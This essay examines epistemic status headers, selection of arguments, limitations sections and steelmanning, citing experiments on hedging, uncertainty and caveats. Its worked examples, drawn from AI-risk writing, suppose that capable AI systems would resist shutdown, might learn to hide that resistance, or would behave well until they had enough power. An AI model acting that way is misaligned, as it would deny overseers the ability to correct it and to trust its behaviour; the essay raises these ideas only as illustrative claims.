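The case for relaxed, informal headers is that they let people publish things they would otherwise keep to themselves. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* gives the example of a well-researched essay on Singapore, which claimed that totalitarian government might make sense on a very small scale. The blogger who wrote it left it unpublished for years because of doubts about the conclusion, but found it easy to share the idea with a caveat when a friend asked about it. A header could supply the same caveat in print. The blogger calls this a hack for publishing "half-baked ideas", but also thinks it is honest and useful, partly because readers who can follow the author's steps are more likely to find the one they reject.

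The blogger also mentions being able to make just as many good arguments for the opposite conclusion. A reader of the Singapore essay would need to know this, and "low confidence" would not convey it. An author might have low confidence because he has barely looked into a subject, or because he has looked hard and found an equally good case for the other side, which his essay leaves out.

Raemon saw a different benefit, which is that a header lets an author write forcefully and state her confidence separately. The blogger Sarah Constantin had written a post that sounded much more confident than she was, and some readers complained. She replied that she found it harder to think while adjusting every phrase to seem modest enough. Another LessWrong user, Gordon Seidoh Worley, preferred that authors write better and deal with doubts in the text, because finding words that match his confidence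 helps him work out what he believes.

Some readers complain that many headers are useless. The user quanticle mostly ignores them, and thinks authors use them to show off how witty and subversive they are. Another user, Said Achmiz, added that readers need a lot of shared background to interpret a free-form note, and that he often lacked it despite having followed the community since before LessWrong existed. But Adam Zerner thought that even the single word "casual" told him that an author had done little research and wasn't especially sure.

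These are individual impressions, and so is the blogger's report of receiving a lot of praise for using headers. Readers who like the headers are more likely to write in and say so than readers who skip them.

Fixed labels would get rid of most of the jokes. One user objected that they would also lose nuance, and quanticle replied that this loss for writers would benefit readers, who could then compare and filter posts. That seems right for confidence, but the labels still wouldn't show how the writer selected the arguments. A clever arguer could truthfully label a one-sided post as his best guess. A form with boxes for the number of arguments found on each side would discourage jokes about as well and give readers much more information.

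### Whether hedging protects the author

An author whose alarming prediction fails may also use the header as an excuse, pointing out that he called the prediction speculative. This helps him only if readers are more lenient toward people who hedge, and the evidence suggests that they mostly aren't.

Collins and Hahn, in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, ran six online experiments on whether hedging protects a speaker's reputation. In each of the first four, participants read about people such as a clinical nurse specialist and rated their reliability from 0 to 10. They then read an implausible claim from each person (the nurse recommends Valium as one of the best remedies for a severe cough) and rated that person again. About half of the 443 participants in the relevant groups saw the bare claims, and the others saw them introduced by "I suspect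 that" or, in the fourth experiment, "I might be wrong, but I think".

Ratings fell about equally in both groups. Depending on how large an effect one assumes is likely, the results were between six and 12 times as probable if hedging made no difference as if it did. The participants had understood the hedges. In the third experiment, they rated the strength of the claims at 4.9 out of 10 with "I suspect" and 7.7 without it, but they still thought less of the nurse for making the claim even when it was hedged.

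The last two experiments used 20 short scenarios and scales from 0 to 100. Collins and Hahn dropped two of the scenarios from the fifth experiment because of a survey error. About 50 people saw each version. In the sixth experiment, participants who had seen a claim also learned that it was wrong.

| What the source told participants | Reliability, truth unknown | Reliability, claim proved wrong |
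|---|---|---|
| No claim | 74 | 77 |
| A bare claim | 51 | 25 |
| "I suspect that…" | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think…" | 49 | 30 |

The only hint that hedging protected people is the 30 in the bottom row. People who had said they might be wrong, and were, scored five points higher than those who hadn't hedged. Collins and Hahn don't regard this as clear evidence, because the margins of error overlap. Five points is also small compared with a fall of about 50.

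If headers work like these hedges, they do little to protect an author's reputation, even when the author is honest. Many newcomers find claims about AI takeover about as implausible as Valium for a cough, and they may think less of the author whether or not he hedges. There is also no sign here that disclosing something is enough to make an author more credible.

Unlike an essayist, the nurse gave no reasons, so the comparison has limits. Collins and Hahn suspect that a surprising claim does less damage when the speaker adds evidence or admits that it is surprising. All the claims in their experiments were also implausible, so hedging might help more when a sensible prediction turns out wrong through bad luck.

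### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

The rewritten header replaces the vague "fairly confident" with "about 65%". Experiments on official statistics offer some support for using numbers, though they tested ranges around a figure rather than probabilities.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, first gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read the figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 when it stood alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Trust in the text's writers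 was about 4.6 in the first two groups and 4.2 in the third.

Across four experiments, the sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The range reduced trust in the figure by only 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the source. Based on these results, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in its *Paper Summary* for expressing uncertainty in numbers, because people then become less sure of the figure, as they should, without losing trust in whoever provided it.

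Readers may still not lower their confidence by the right amount. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot", but readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. They responded to the presence of a warning much more than to its size. Readers might therefore lower their confidence by the same small amount whether an author left out two minor objections or 15 major ones.

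Trust also depended on how the same range was worded. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered trust in the figure by about 0.1 points, while adding "±99,000" lowered it by about half a point. Putting "an estimated" before the figure had no effect on how uncertain it seemed, so words like "arguably" or "roughly" may also fail to convey an author's doubt.

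The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a subject that divides British opinion. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way everyone else did. If that holds for AI risk, a header could work equally well for readers whatever their views.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in this figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

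Their second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, is the closest of these experiments to a p(doom) because it included a forecast. Participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Those who also saw a range of 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast as no more uncertain than those who saw only the single number did, even though the top of the range is almost three times the bottom. In this study, at least, readers may have kept their trust in the source because they didn't take in what the numbers meant.

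Two recent reviews also find that admitting uncertainty does little harm to an author's credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 showed no effect individually. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators very slightly more credible (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect.

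These findings apply only loosely to disclosing how arguments were selected. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about a figure itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it, and their experiments deal with the direct kind. "I left out nine arguments" is closer to the indirect kind, and readers might take it differently, for instance as a confession of bias.

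Readers struggle to judge the size of an uncertainty without help, so an author can tell them how far she thinks they should change their beliefs, as one commenter on *Epistemic status* does in his own headers. In the rewritten header, that line might be: "If the five arguments below leave you nearly certain, you should probably come down to about 65%, because of the nine I haven't shown you." A reader who trusts the author's judgement can follow this without knowing anything about pools or probability theory.

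### Remembering the argument and forgetting the header

Readers may also notice the header and then forget it. *Epistemic status* warns that people often accept a post's conclusions despite a note at the top calling them rough thoughts, especially when the author has some expertise or standing. Its writer also worries that headers can make authors falsely confident that they have added enough caveats. These concerns come from reading many forum posts, not from a test.

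Psychologists call a similar pattern the sleeper effect. A message becomes more persuasive after a delay because people remember what it said but forget why they doubted it. Experimenters have found the effect more reliably when the warning came after the message than before it, which is a reason to put the header at the top. But those warnings usually said that the source was untrustworthy or the message was false, and people may not forget that they were shown five of 20 arguments at the same rate.

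The experiments on hedging and on statistics can't settle this, because participants gave their ratings straight after reading. In Collins and Hahn's second experiment, about 76% of the people who had seen hedged claims did pass a short recall test, or 84% if near-synonyms counted. But they had only just read the claims, they knew that a memory test might follow, and the word "suspect" was in capitals. Someone who skims a forum post and thinks of it again a month later will presumably do worse.

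Forgetting matters more when beliefs pass from person to person. *Epistemic status* gives the example of three people, A, B and C. C adopts a belief because A and B both hold it, and A and B become more confident when they see that C agrees. But B believed it only because A did, so all three are relying on one person's judgement. If B had written "I mostly believe this because A does", C could have counted one opinion instead of two. If C forgets that line, or hears of B's view from someone who left it out, she will count two opinions again.

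People who quote a post usually quote an argument from it without the header. The explainer's advice is to state uncertainty clearly and repeatedly in the body of the post, and an author can disclose selection the same way. For example, an author might introduce an argument with "This is the strongest of the 11 I found in favour, and the best reply to it is number 14 on my list." Anyone who copies the paragraph then copies the disclosure too, and a reader who remembers the argument is more likely to remember that it had a reply.

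## Writing a section of considerations against the conclusion

An author can use a header to say that he found nine arguments against his claim, but a header has no room to explain them. He can explain some of them in a section of considerations against the claim. He chooses which objections to include, just as he chooses the arguments for his case, but readers who see both sides on the page can easily forget that he selected the objections.

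### Five arguments for and two against

In the pool model, five favourable arguments raised a face-value reader's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 88%. If the author also includes two objections, they cancel two of the five arguments, and the remaining three raise the reader's confidence to 77%.

Including objections hardly changes how confident the reader should be. Suppose the author has a pool of 20 arguments and shows five for the claim and two against whenever he can. He can do this more than 99.9% of the time if the claim is true and 95% of the time if it is false, so the reader should be 51% confident in the claim, the same as without the objections. Nearly any pool of 20 contains two objections, so seeing two on the page gives her almost no evidence about the claim.

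The section therefore helps the face-value reader by accident, reducing her error from 37 points to 26. A more suspicious reader may end up further from the truth. Suppose she doesn't know the size of the pool and thinks 5, 10 and 20 equally likely. After seeing only the five favourable arguments, she should settle on 59%. If the two objections convince her that the author has now shown everything he found, she will move up to 77%. This worry is realistic because research on two-sided messages suggests that raising and answering objections can make a case more persuasive.

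If the author had found only seven arguments and shown them all, 77% would be correct, but the page would look the same.

Showing equal numbers for and against doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make a fairly strong case look evenly balanced. A reader who takes five arguments on each side at face value will give the claim a 50% probability, but if 12 of the author's 20 arguments favour it, she should give it 84%.

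As in a header, it helps the reader more if the writer says how many arguments he left out on each side. If he presents five arguments for the conclusion and two against, and adds that he omitted six for and seven against, the reader can work out that the full pool has 11 for and nine against, and settle on a probability of 69%.

### Collecting and ranking the objections

An author should collect objections before he drafts, because a finished draft gives him a conclusion to defend. He may also know of problems that he wouldn't think to mention. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) cites Horton's survey of the people who wrote ten papers in the medical journal *The Lancet*. When Horton asked them directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of the published article. Before he starts writing, an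 author can have a friend ask him for the best argument against his claim, and write down his own answer.

He then records his current estimate and works out how far each objection moves it. Percentage points are an awkward unit for this because an objection's effect in points depends on when he considers it. An objection that halves his odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) lowers his estimate by 11 points, from 85% to 74%, if he considers it first, but by 14 points, from 79% to 65%, if he considers it last, after the others have lowered his estimate. He can avoid the problem by ranking the objections by their effect on the odds, or by testing each one against the same starting estimate.

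Medical journals have similar advice on describing a study's limitations. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* recommends reporting every limitation that may have affected the evidence, discussing the direction and size of the bias, and putting the one or two main limitations in the abstract. Keserlioglu and colleagues list the requirements of seven reporting guidelines, and one of these guidelines, for observational studies, also includes discussing the direction and size of bias.

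Writers on AI can easily overlook whether a consideration counts against their conclusion or could also support it. Suppose an author relies on a forecast of when AI systems will outperform people at most work, and concedes that such forecasts are unreliable. The systems could arrive later or sooner than he expects. If he lists the unreliability as a consideration against his alarming conclusion, the section will look more self-critical than it is.

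Once the writer has ranked the objections, he presents the ones that moved him most, says how many he left out and why, and gives his estimate before and after considering the objections. He should also say how much the omitted ones moved him in total, because many objections can add up even if each is weaker than those he presented.

### The procedure on two arguments

In the last section, the author of a post arguing that highly capable AI systems would resist shutdown had found nine objections and covered none of them. Suppose he now adds this section (and corrects the header to match):

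> Before weighing the objections, I thought this claim was 85% likely to be true. I now think it is 65% likely. The objection that moved me most is that companies may mainly build systems that finish one task and stop, and such systems would have little reason to care what happens to them afterwards. This halved my odds and took me to 74%. Three of my five arguments assume long-term goals, so they fail if the objection is right. The next objection is that resistance would probably appear first in weaker systems, where developers could notice and correct it. This took me to 68%, which already allows for my partial reply that training might teach a system to hide its resistance. I left out seven other objections, which together took me from 68% to 65%. Three of them restate the first one, and the other four seemed weak to me. All nine are listed at the end.

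The sentence about the seven omitted objections gives readers important information. The second objection cut his odds by a quarter, and if readers knew only that each of the seven was weaker than that, his final estimate could be anywhere from 22% to 68%. They still have to trust his opinion that the four were weak, but they can look those four up.

The same procedure works for a sceptic. Suppose she argues that AI systems are very unlikely to take control from humanity by 2100, because businesses and governments take decades to hand important decisions to a new technology, and this leaves time to find dangerous faults. Her section might read:

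> I collected 12 objections before writing, and weighing them raised my estimate of the risk from 1% to 3%. The strongest is that AI companies use new systems for their own research first, so slow adoption in hospitals or banks doesn't prevent an accident at the AI companies. This raised my estimate to 2%. The second is that extra time helps only if the faults show, and a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass years of testing. I don't have a good reply to this objection, which raised my estimate to 2.5%. I left out the other ten. Six concern misuse by people, which is outside my claim, and didn't change my estimate. The remaining four raised it to 3%.

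The objections tripled her estimate, from 1% to 3%, which matters to a reader deciding how much to spend on prevention. If she had reported only a two-point change, that would have been true but sounded trivial. Authors who start near 0% or 100% should always give their estimates from both before and after considering the objections, so that readers can see the ratio as well as the difference.

Either author could still cheat by inventing a high or low starting estimate to look open-minded, and nobody could check it unless the author had written it down beforehand.

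### A trial of limitations sections

The nearest evidence on how readers respond comes from medicine. For *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz and colleagues (2014) took the abstracts of 30 systematic reviews, which assess the available studies on a question together, that had all concluded a treatment worked. They added a limitations section of one or two sentences to each abstract, just before the conclusion. The median section had 27 words and mentioned two problems, such as small samples or the likelihood that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished.

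The researchers also hid the names of the treatments, authors and journals. Nine of the original abstracts mentioned limitations, and they deleted those mentions from the version without a limitations section.

The researchers emailed 4,807 people who had published clinical trials, stopping once 300 clinicians had taken part. Each clinician read one abstract, with or without the section, and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

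| Question | Average without the section | Average with it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the results | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence in the conclusion | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.6) |
| Confidence that the treatment could help patients | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence that the results could influence their practice | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.5) |
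| Rigour of the review | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

The section had no detectable effect on any of the five answers. The clinicians who saw it rated the reviews as slightly more rigorous, as one would expect if admitting faults earned the reviewers some trust, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Yavchitz and colleagues designed the trial to detect a one-point fall in confidence. Their interval includes falls of up to 0.7 points, so they may have missed a modest effect.

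They suggest that the readers' expertise could explain the result. About half of the clinicians had helped with a systematic review, and people who have done so already know that reviews tend to miss unpublished studies. A reader who has already allowed for a problem shouldn't lose confidence when the author admits it. The scores fit this explanation, since they were low but still had plenty of room to fall. Even without the limitations section, average confidence was below the middle of the scale, although these were published reviews with favourable conclusions.

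A later experiment casts doubt on expertise as a full explanation. In *The Impact of Information Presentation and Cognitive Dissonance*, Béchard, Kimmerle and colleagues (2022) showed 259 Americans and Canadians with university degrees a summary of a review of bicycle helmet laws. Only about one in six said that such laws fell within their professional expertise. Half of the participants saw a version with an added paragraph, highlighted by a logo, on weaknesses of the underlying studies, such as missing control groups. The paragraph had no clear effect on how tentative the findings seemed (a rise of 0.2 on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5) or on support for the laws.

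These readers did respond to the findings themselves. Support was 0.8 points higher among those who read that the laws increased helmet use than among those who read that there was no evidence of this. When Béchard and colleagues asked which part of the summary had been most useful for answering the questions, only 15 of the 128 people who had seen the limitations paragraph chose it, while three times as many chose the key messages.

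This suggests that the result in medicine could also be explained by the unchanged conclusion. Yavchitz and colleagues added a warning but did not change the sentence after it, so the last thing the clinicians read was a statement that the treatment worked.

Researchers have found clearer effects when they changed how favourable the text was. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), 300 clinicians read about cancer treatments that had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main measure. Half read the original abstracts, which made the treatments sound better than the results justified, and half read versions without this spin. Those who read the originals rated the treatments 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* reports larger differences,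 between 1.7 and 2.3 points, among patients and their caregivers.

The comparison is rough. The effect on the clinicians was 0.7 points, about equal to the largest fall that Yavchitz and colleagues couldn't rule out. Still, an author who accepts an objection would be wise to rewrite the conclusion as well as list the objection. In the shutdown example, "AI systems more capable than people would resist shutdown" could become "I think it is about 65% likely that such systems would resist shutdown, mostly because I expect companies to give them long-term goals."

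### Caveats in science news

Experiments on science news seem at first to contradict the medical trial. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) showed people nine short news stories, such as one about extra testosterone reducing empathy. Some stories ended with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising. Others added a specific reason, such as that the test was simple and covered only part of what the scientists wanted to measure. Participants rated how confident the researchers were, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered this rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19.

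But these ratings are about the researchers' confidence, while Yavchitz and colleagues asked clinicians about their own confidence. A reader can notice that an author is cautious and still be just as convinced of what he wrote. Bott and colleagues say they don't know whether caveats change people's decisions, though they are optimistic.

Other differences between the set-ups made the caveats in the news stories easier to notice. Each participant read some stories with a caveat and some without, and could compare them, whereas each clinician read a single abstract. The caveat was also the last thing participants read before the question. Someone who reads many essays on AI risk may notice which authors include a considerations-against section, but someone who reads a single essay has nothing to compare it with.

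Another experiment should worry anyone who judges authors by whether they list objections. Bott and colleagues wrote nonsense caveats, which began with words like "One limitation of the research" but then gave a fact that didn't limit the findings. In the testosterone story, for example, the caveat was that the hormone had also increased activity in a brain region whose function scientists debate. This made the researchers seem about six points less confident. The same fact had no such effect when it was presented as an exciting development.

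So readers respond partly to the label and partly to the content, since the specific caveats had more effect than the general ones and the sensible caveats had more effect than the nonsensical ones. But their response to the content is weak at best, and an author can seem cautious by listing objections that don't weaken his case.

The experiments do remove one excuse for leaving objections out, which is that caveats might bore people. Bott and colleagues found that caveats had no detectable effect on how interesting or easy to understand the stories were. In one test, an appealing topic raised interest by 10 points out of 100, while adding or removing a caveat changed it by 0.2. They also cite an earlier count in which only 14% of 428 British press releases on health research included a suitable caveat.

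They also asked 29 journalism students to choose newsworthy press releases in a mock newsroom. The students were about as likely to choose a release with a caveat as one without. When the release had a caveat, 17 of the reasons they gave concerned this kind of caution and 306 concerned other things, such as the size of the audience. Working editors might be less forgiving of caveats, and a full section of objections is much longer than a caveat.

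### Whether reviewers add objections or only hedges

An author who won't look for objections may list more of them if someone else insists. Keserlioglu and colleagues tested this by comparing the submitted manuscripts of 446 medical trial reports with the versions that 28 journals published after peer review. They used software to count the sentences in which authors acknowledged a limitation and to score each discussion section for hedges such as "may" and "suggest".

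The average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.5 to 3.9. Of the 202 manuscripts that had mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one by the time they were published. Eight manuscripts that had mentioned limitations no longer mentioned any. The hedging score barely changed, from 7.1 to 7.3 per 100 words. Peer review therefore seems to add statements about a study's limitations while leaving the tone almost the same.

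This is better for readers, who can do more with a specific weakness than with another "may". But the steady hedging score may miss some changes. Keserlioglu and colleagues looked closely at two of the papers and found that reviewers asked for some claims to be weaker and others to be less speculative, changes that would cancel out in the score.

The evidence for the extra limitations isn't conclusive. After adjusting for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and how many authors came from English-speaking countries, the estimated increase was 0.6 sentences, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.5. The study had no comparison group of papers that authors revised without reviewers, and it excluded papers that the journals rejected. The software also didn't measure whether the new limitations were important.

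More than two-thirds of the manuscripts that mentioned no limitations before review still mentioned none afterward, even though these journals publish their reviewers' reports. An essayist who sends a draft to friends should expect less help from them unless he asks specifically for objections. He could send his ranked list of objections with the draft and ask which one he has placed too low.

### Weak objections, instant replies and unchanged conclusions

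Authors can easily fill a section of considerations against the conclusion without conceding anything. *BAGELS* (2025), which introduces a dataset of limitations from scientific papers, cites earlier work showing that authors who have to list limitations sometimes choose generic or irrelevant ones. The equivalent in writing about AI risk is "the future is hard to predict", which applies to every claim about the future. The ranking step exposes this kind of objection because the author has to write next to it that it did not change his estimate.

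Writers sometimes choose weak objections because they fear that strong ones will count against them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tries to reduce this fear in its author checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces. NeurIPS promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and warns authors that they will be worse off if reviewers find a limitation they didn't mention. Nobody can promise essayists lenient readers, but the warning applies to them too, especially if they post on a forum where critics can reply.

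Authors' interests probably also matter. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 300 biomedical papers from 2007 and found that those with industry support listed about 0.65 fewer limitations than comparable papers without it. An author whose job depends on AI being dangerous or safe may be similarly tempted to leave out considerations against their conclusion.

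Other authors choose good objections but answer each one before readers have had time to consider it, as in "Although some companies may build systems that stop after one task, competition will soon push them towards more ambitious ones." Bott and colleagues suspect that readers pay less attention to a caveat in a subordinate clause like this, because the grammar marks it as background, but they haven't tested this. It is safer to give the objection its own sentences, so that readers can consider it before they reach the reply.

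Replies are also selected, because the author picks his best one and usually omits what the critic would say next. In the pool model, a face-value reader who accepts his replies to both objections goes back from 77% to 88%, and she may also trust him more for having raised the objections. A good reply still belongs in the piece, since readers would be worse informed without it, but the author should say how much of the objection survives. The first example does this by noting that the 68% already allows for a partial reply. If none of the objections he lists survives even in part, readers may reasonably wonder why he chose those.

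The most common failure in medical papers is a conclusion that ignores the limitations. Of the 300 papers Ter Riet and colleagues examined, 219 acknowledged at least one limitation, typically three, but 183 of those 219 (84%) did not temper their conclusions accordingly. Some of these limitations were presumably too small to matter. But only 16 of the 300 papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract, so people who read only the abstract rarely saw one.

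An essay on AI risk can fail the same way if its author wrote the summary, title and last paragraph before thinking about the objections and didn't revise them afterward. The author can check for this by reading the conclusion alone and asking whether it gives his final estimate or his first one.

Objections placed far from the argument they damage may also come too late. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and soon afterwards that the closet was empty. Many still cited the cylinders when asked about the cause. Caveats worked better than that correction in Bott and colleagues' own study, perhaps because they corrected things readers had inferred rather than been told. To be safe, an author can mention a serious objection both beside the argument it threatens and in the section at the end.

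Some readers react too strongly instead. *A very first clue on the subject* describes focus groups on plain-language summaries of psychological research. Many participants liked seeing conflicts of interest and possible biases. But one member of the public lost faith in the summaries altogether, and another, after reading that more studies were needed, said, "I can't rely on that at all". Participants in every group wanted an overall statement of how reliable the results were. In a considerations-against section, the author's final estimate serves as that statement. Without it, a reader who has just read two strong objections has to guess whether the author still believes the claim.

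## Steelmanning the opposing view

An author who lists objections to his claim also decides how to word them, and his opponents may not recognise them as their own. Writers who worry about this often promise to "steelman" the other side. The word can refer to several standards, and some give readers more information than others about how the arguments were selected.

### Who decides whether the summary is good enough

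A steelman can be a view that nobody holds, and authors decide for themselves whether they have made the opposing case as strong as possible.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends rules that let the opponent judge whether her position has been restated well. He credits them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes them in *Against steelmanning*. A critic should first restate the other person's position so well that she says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list their points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything he has learned from her before he criticises.

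The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2011), proposed an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested that he join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among five real ones. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

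The test works only if the judges don't know which writers are pretending. The law professor Ilya Somin tried writing as a liberal for readers who knew he was a libertarian, and more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributes this partly to the readers being on guard. Readers of an essay on AI risk usually know which side its author is on too, so the author has to take the test separately and report the result.

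### What readers learn about selection

Readers learn very little from a steelman about how the arguments were selected, because the author can only steelman objections he has come across. If he has seen a random half of the objections to his claim, there is a 50% chance that he has missed the strongest one. He will then steelman the best objection he knows of without realizing that a stronger one exists, and readers can't tell from the text whether this has happened.

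An opponent who checks the summary can add missing arguments. In the earlier example, an author had found 11 arguments for his claim about shutdown and nine against, which supported 69% confidence. If an opponent adds two objections the author hadn't seen, the tally becomes 11 to 11, and a reader who counts them like the rest should drop to 50%. That drop is slightly too large, because the opponent was looking only for objections. But the author's reading on LessWrong had probably biased the original count in favor of his claim, so the two biases partly cancel.

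The opponent's approval alone is less informative than her corrections. She may have approved a fair summary of her own view without knowing about the other objections the author had collected. As with any outside reviewers, the author should say how many people he asked, how he chose them and what he changed in response.

An author who passes an ideological Turing test has shown that he knows what people who hold the opposing view say. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, argue that knowing the whole pool of reasons people give for a view is more valuable than being able to construct the single best one. But an author can know those reasons and still leave them out of his essay, so passing the test rules out ignorance as the explanation for a one-sided essay but doesn't rule out cherry-picking.

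### Arguments that nobody makes

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger calls steelmanning a useful skill that most arguments don't need. He says that what someone believes is a factual question, and that an author who replaces a mistaken belief with a more sensible one answers it wrongly and makes the mistake harder to notice. Bensinger would rather people learned to describe their opponents' actual beliefs and reasoning. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who complained that steelmen of his own arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

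The blogger Ozy Brennan argued in 2016 that a steelman easily turns into a straw man, a version of a view weakened to make it easy to refute. Smith repeats the argument, reasoning that an idea's critics can't be relied on to present its best version. When a *Washington Post* editor asked him to make the strongest case for Donald Trump's economic proposals, he refused. He thinks mass deportation is a bad policy, so his honest case for it might be feeble, or might rest on a reason its supporters dislike, such as making room for more legal immigration. He could avoid this by arguing like a hired lawyer, but then he would be making the policy sound better than he believes it is.

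The same thing can easily happen in writing about AI. An author who fears an AI takeover may think the only plausible reason for calm is that researchers will learn to give AI systems the right goals. He answers that argument carefully, but many sceptics argue instead that businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, and he hasn't answered them. He chose the argument he found most plausible, which is a poor way to find out why other people disagree.

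Writers can also filter out arguments by being polite. A commenter under Bensinger's post described a debating website whose moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good, and so banned cynical arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor make a cynical argument when they suspect that a high p(doom) has become a signal of commitment. An author who wants to be nice to both sides might leave that suspicion out of a steelman, even though it is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

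The *Post* editor wanted a steelman because she thought readers would see that Trump's critics were arguing in good faith and would find their criticisms more persuasive. She was hoping for a trust effect, in which an author gains credibility by disclosing something, whatever it is. A weak steelman could produce that effect just as well, at least among readers who don't know the better arguments.

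### The case for steelmanning anyway

Zack Davis thinks Bensinger "has it backwards". In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), he replies that imitating an opponent is the niche skill, and that discussions shouldn't be organised around it. One of Bensinger's commenters argues that someone reading a philosophy paper that attacks another paper mainly wants to know whether the other paper's conclusions are true, so if its argument is bad but a similar one is good, the critic should find the good one. Bensinger agreed that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider the strong arguments on both sides, and added that this holds even if no opponent has offered a weaker version to improve.

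The commenter also recalled arguing about free will with a religious person for more than an hour. The other person finally said they had agreed with his main point all along and objected only to how he put it. He thinks that if they had restated his view in their own terms sooner, the two could have spent the hour on their real disagreements.

Another commenter defends steelmanning for a reason that applies to AI risk in particular. People tend to keep reading about AI risk only if the first arguments convince them, so the best-informed people will mostly be believers. The sceptics' objections may then look naive because nobody has developed them. Steelmanning those objections could recover something useful, although the commenter suggests that paying reasonable sceptics to study the arguments might work better.

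This also weakens an inference Caplan draws from his test. He thinks a view is more likely to be correct if nearly everyone who can explain it well accepts it, and less likely if many of them reject it. If only the convinced bother to learn the arguments for AI risk, nearly everyone who can explain them will accept them, whether or not they are sound.

Both sides of this dispute have a point, and an essay can include both the arguments opponents make and stronger ones the author constructs. The harm comes when readers can't tell which is which. "Sceptics argue that adoption will be slow" and "I think a better argument for scepticism would be this" are both useful if the author keeps them distinct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also dislikes steelmanning as a way to communicate, suggests telling an opponent that you accept her conclusion for a different reason and asking whether that is good enough.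 She may say no if her later conclusions depend on her own reason.

### How well people imitate their opponents

Brand and colleagues asked 600 people in the UK to write three reasons for their own position on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side had written them. An imitation of the other side's reasons passed the strict measure if people who held that view agreed or strongly agreed with it, and passed the relative measure if it scored about as well as the average genuine reason.

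| Writers imitating the other side | Passed strict measure | Passed relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | 44% | 66% |

Vegans look much worse than non-vegans on the strict measure, but this is because non-vegans gave even genuine arguments against veganism an average of only 4.5 out of 7. An imitation could therefore pass the relative measure with a rating of "neither agree nor disagree". If opponents are unenthusiastic about an author's summary of their view, the author should find out how they rate their own side's writing before concluding that the summary failed.

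Brand and colleagues also removed insults before anyone rated the reasons. One writer's remark about "idiots" who think vaccines will make them magnetic became "I think I will become magnetic". The scores therefore reflect whether writers knew their opponents' reasons, but not any contempt they expressed, which readers of an essay would see.

People who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and on the strict measure for veganism they were less likely to pass. So an author who says in his header that he has read a lot by the other side gives readers little reason to trust his summary.

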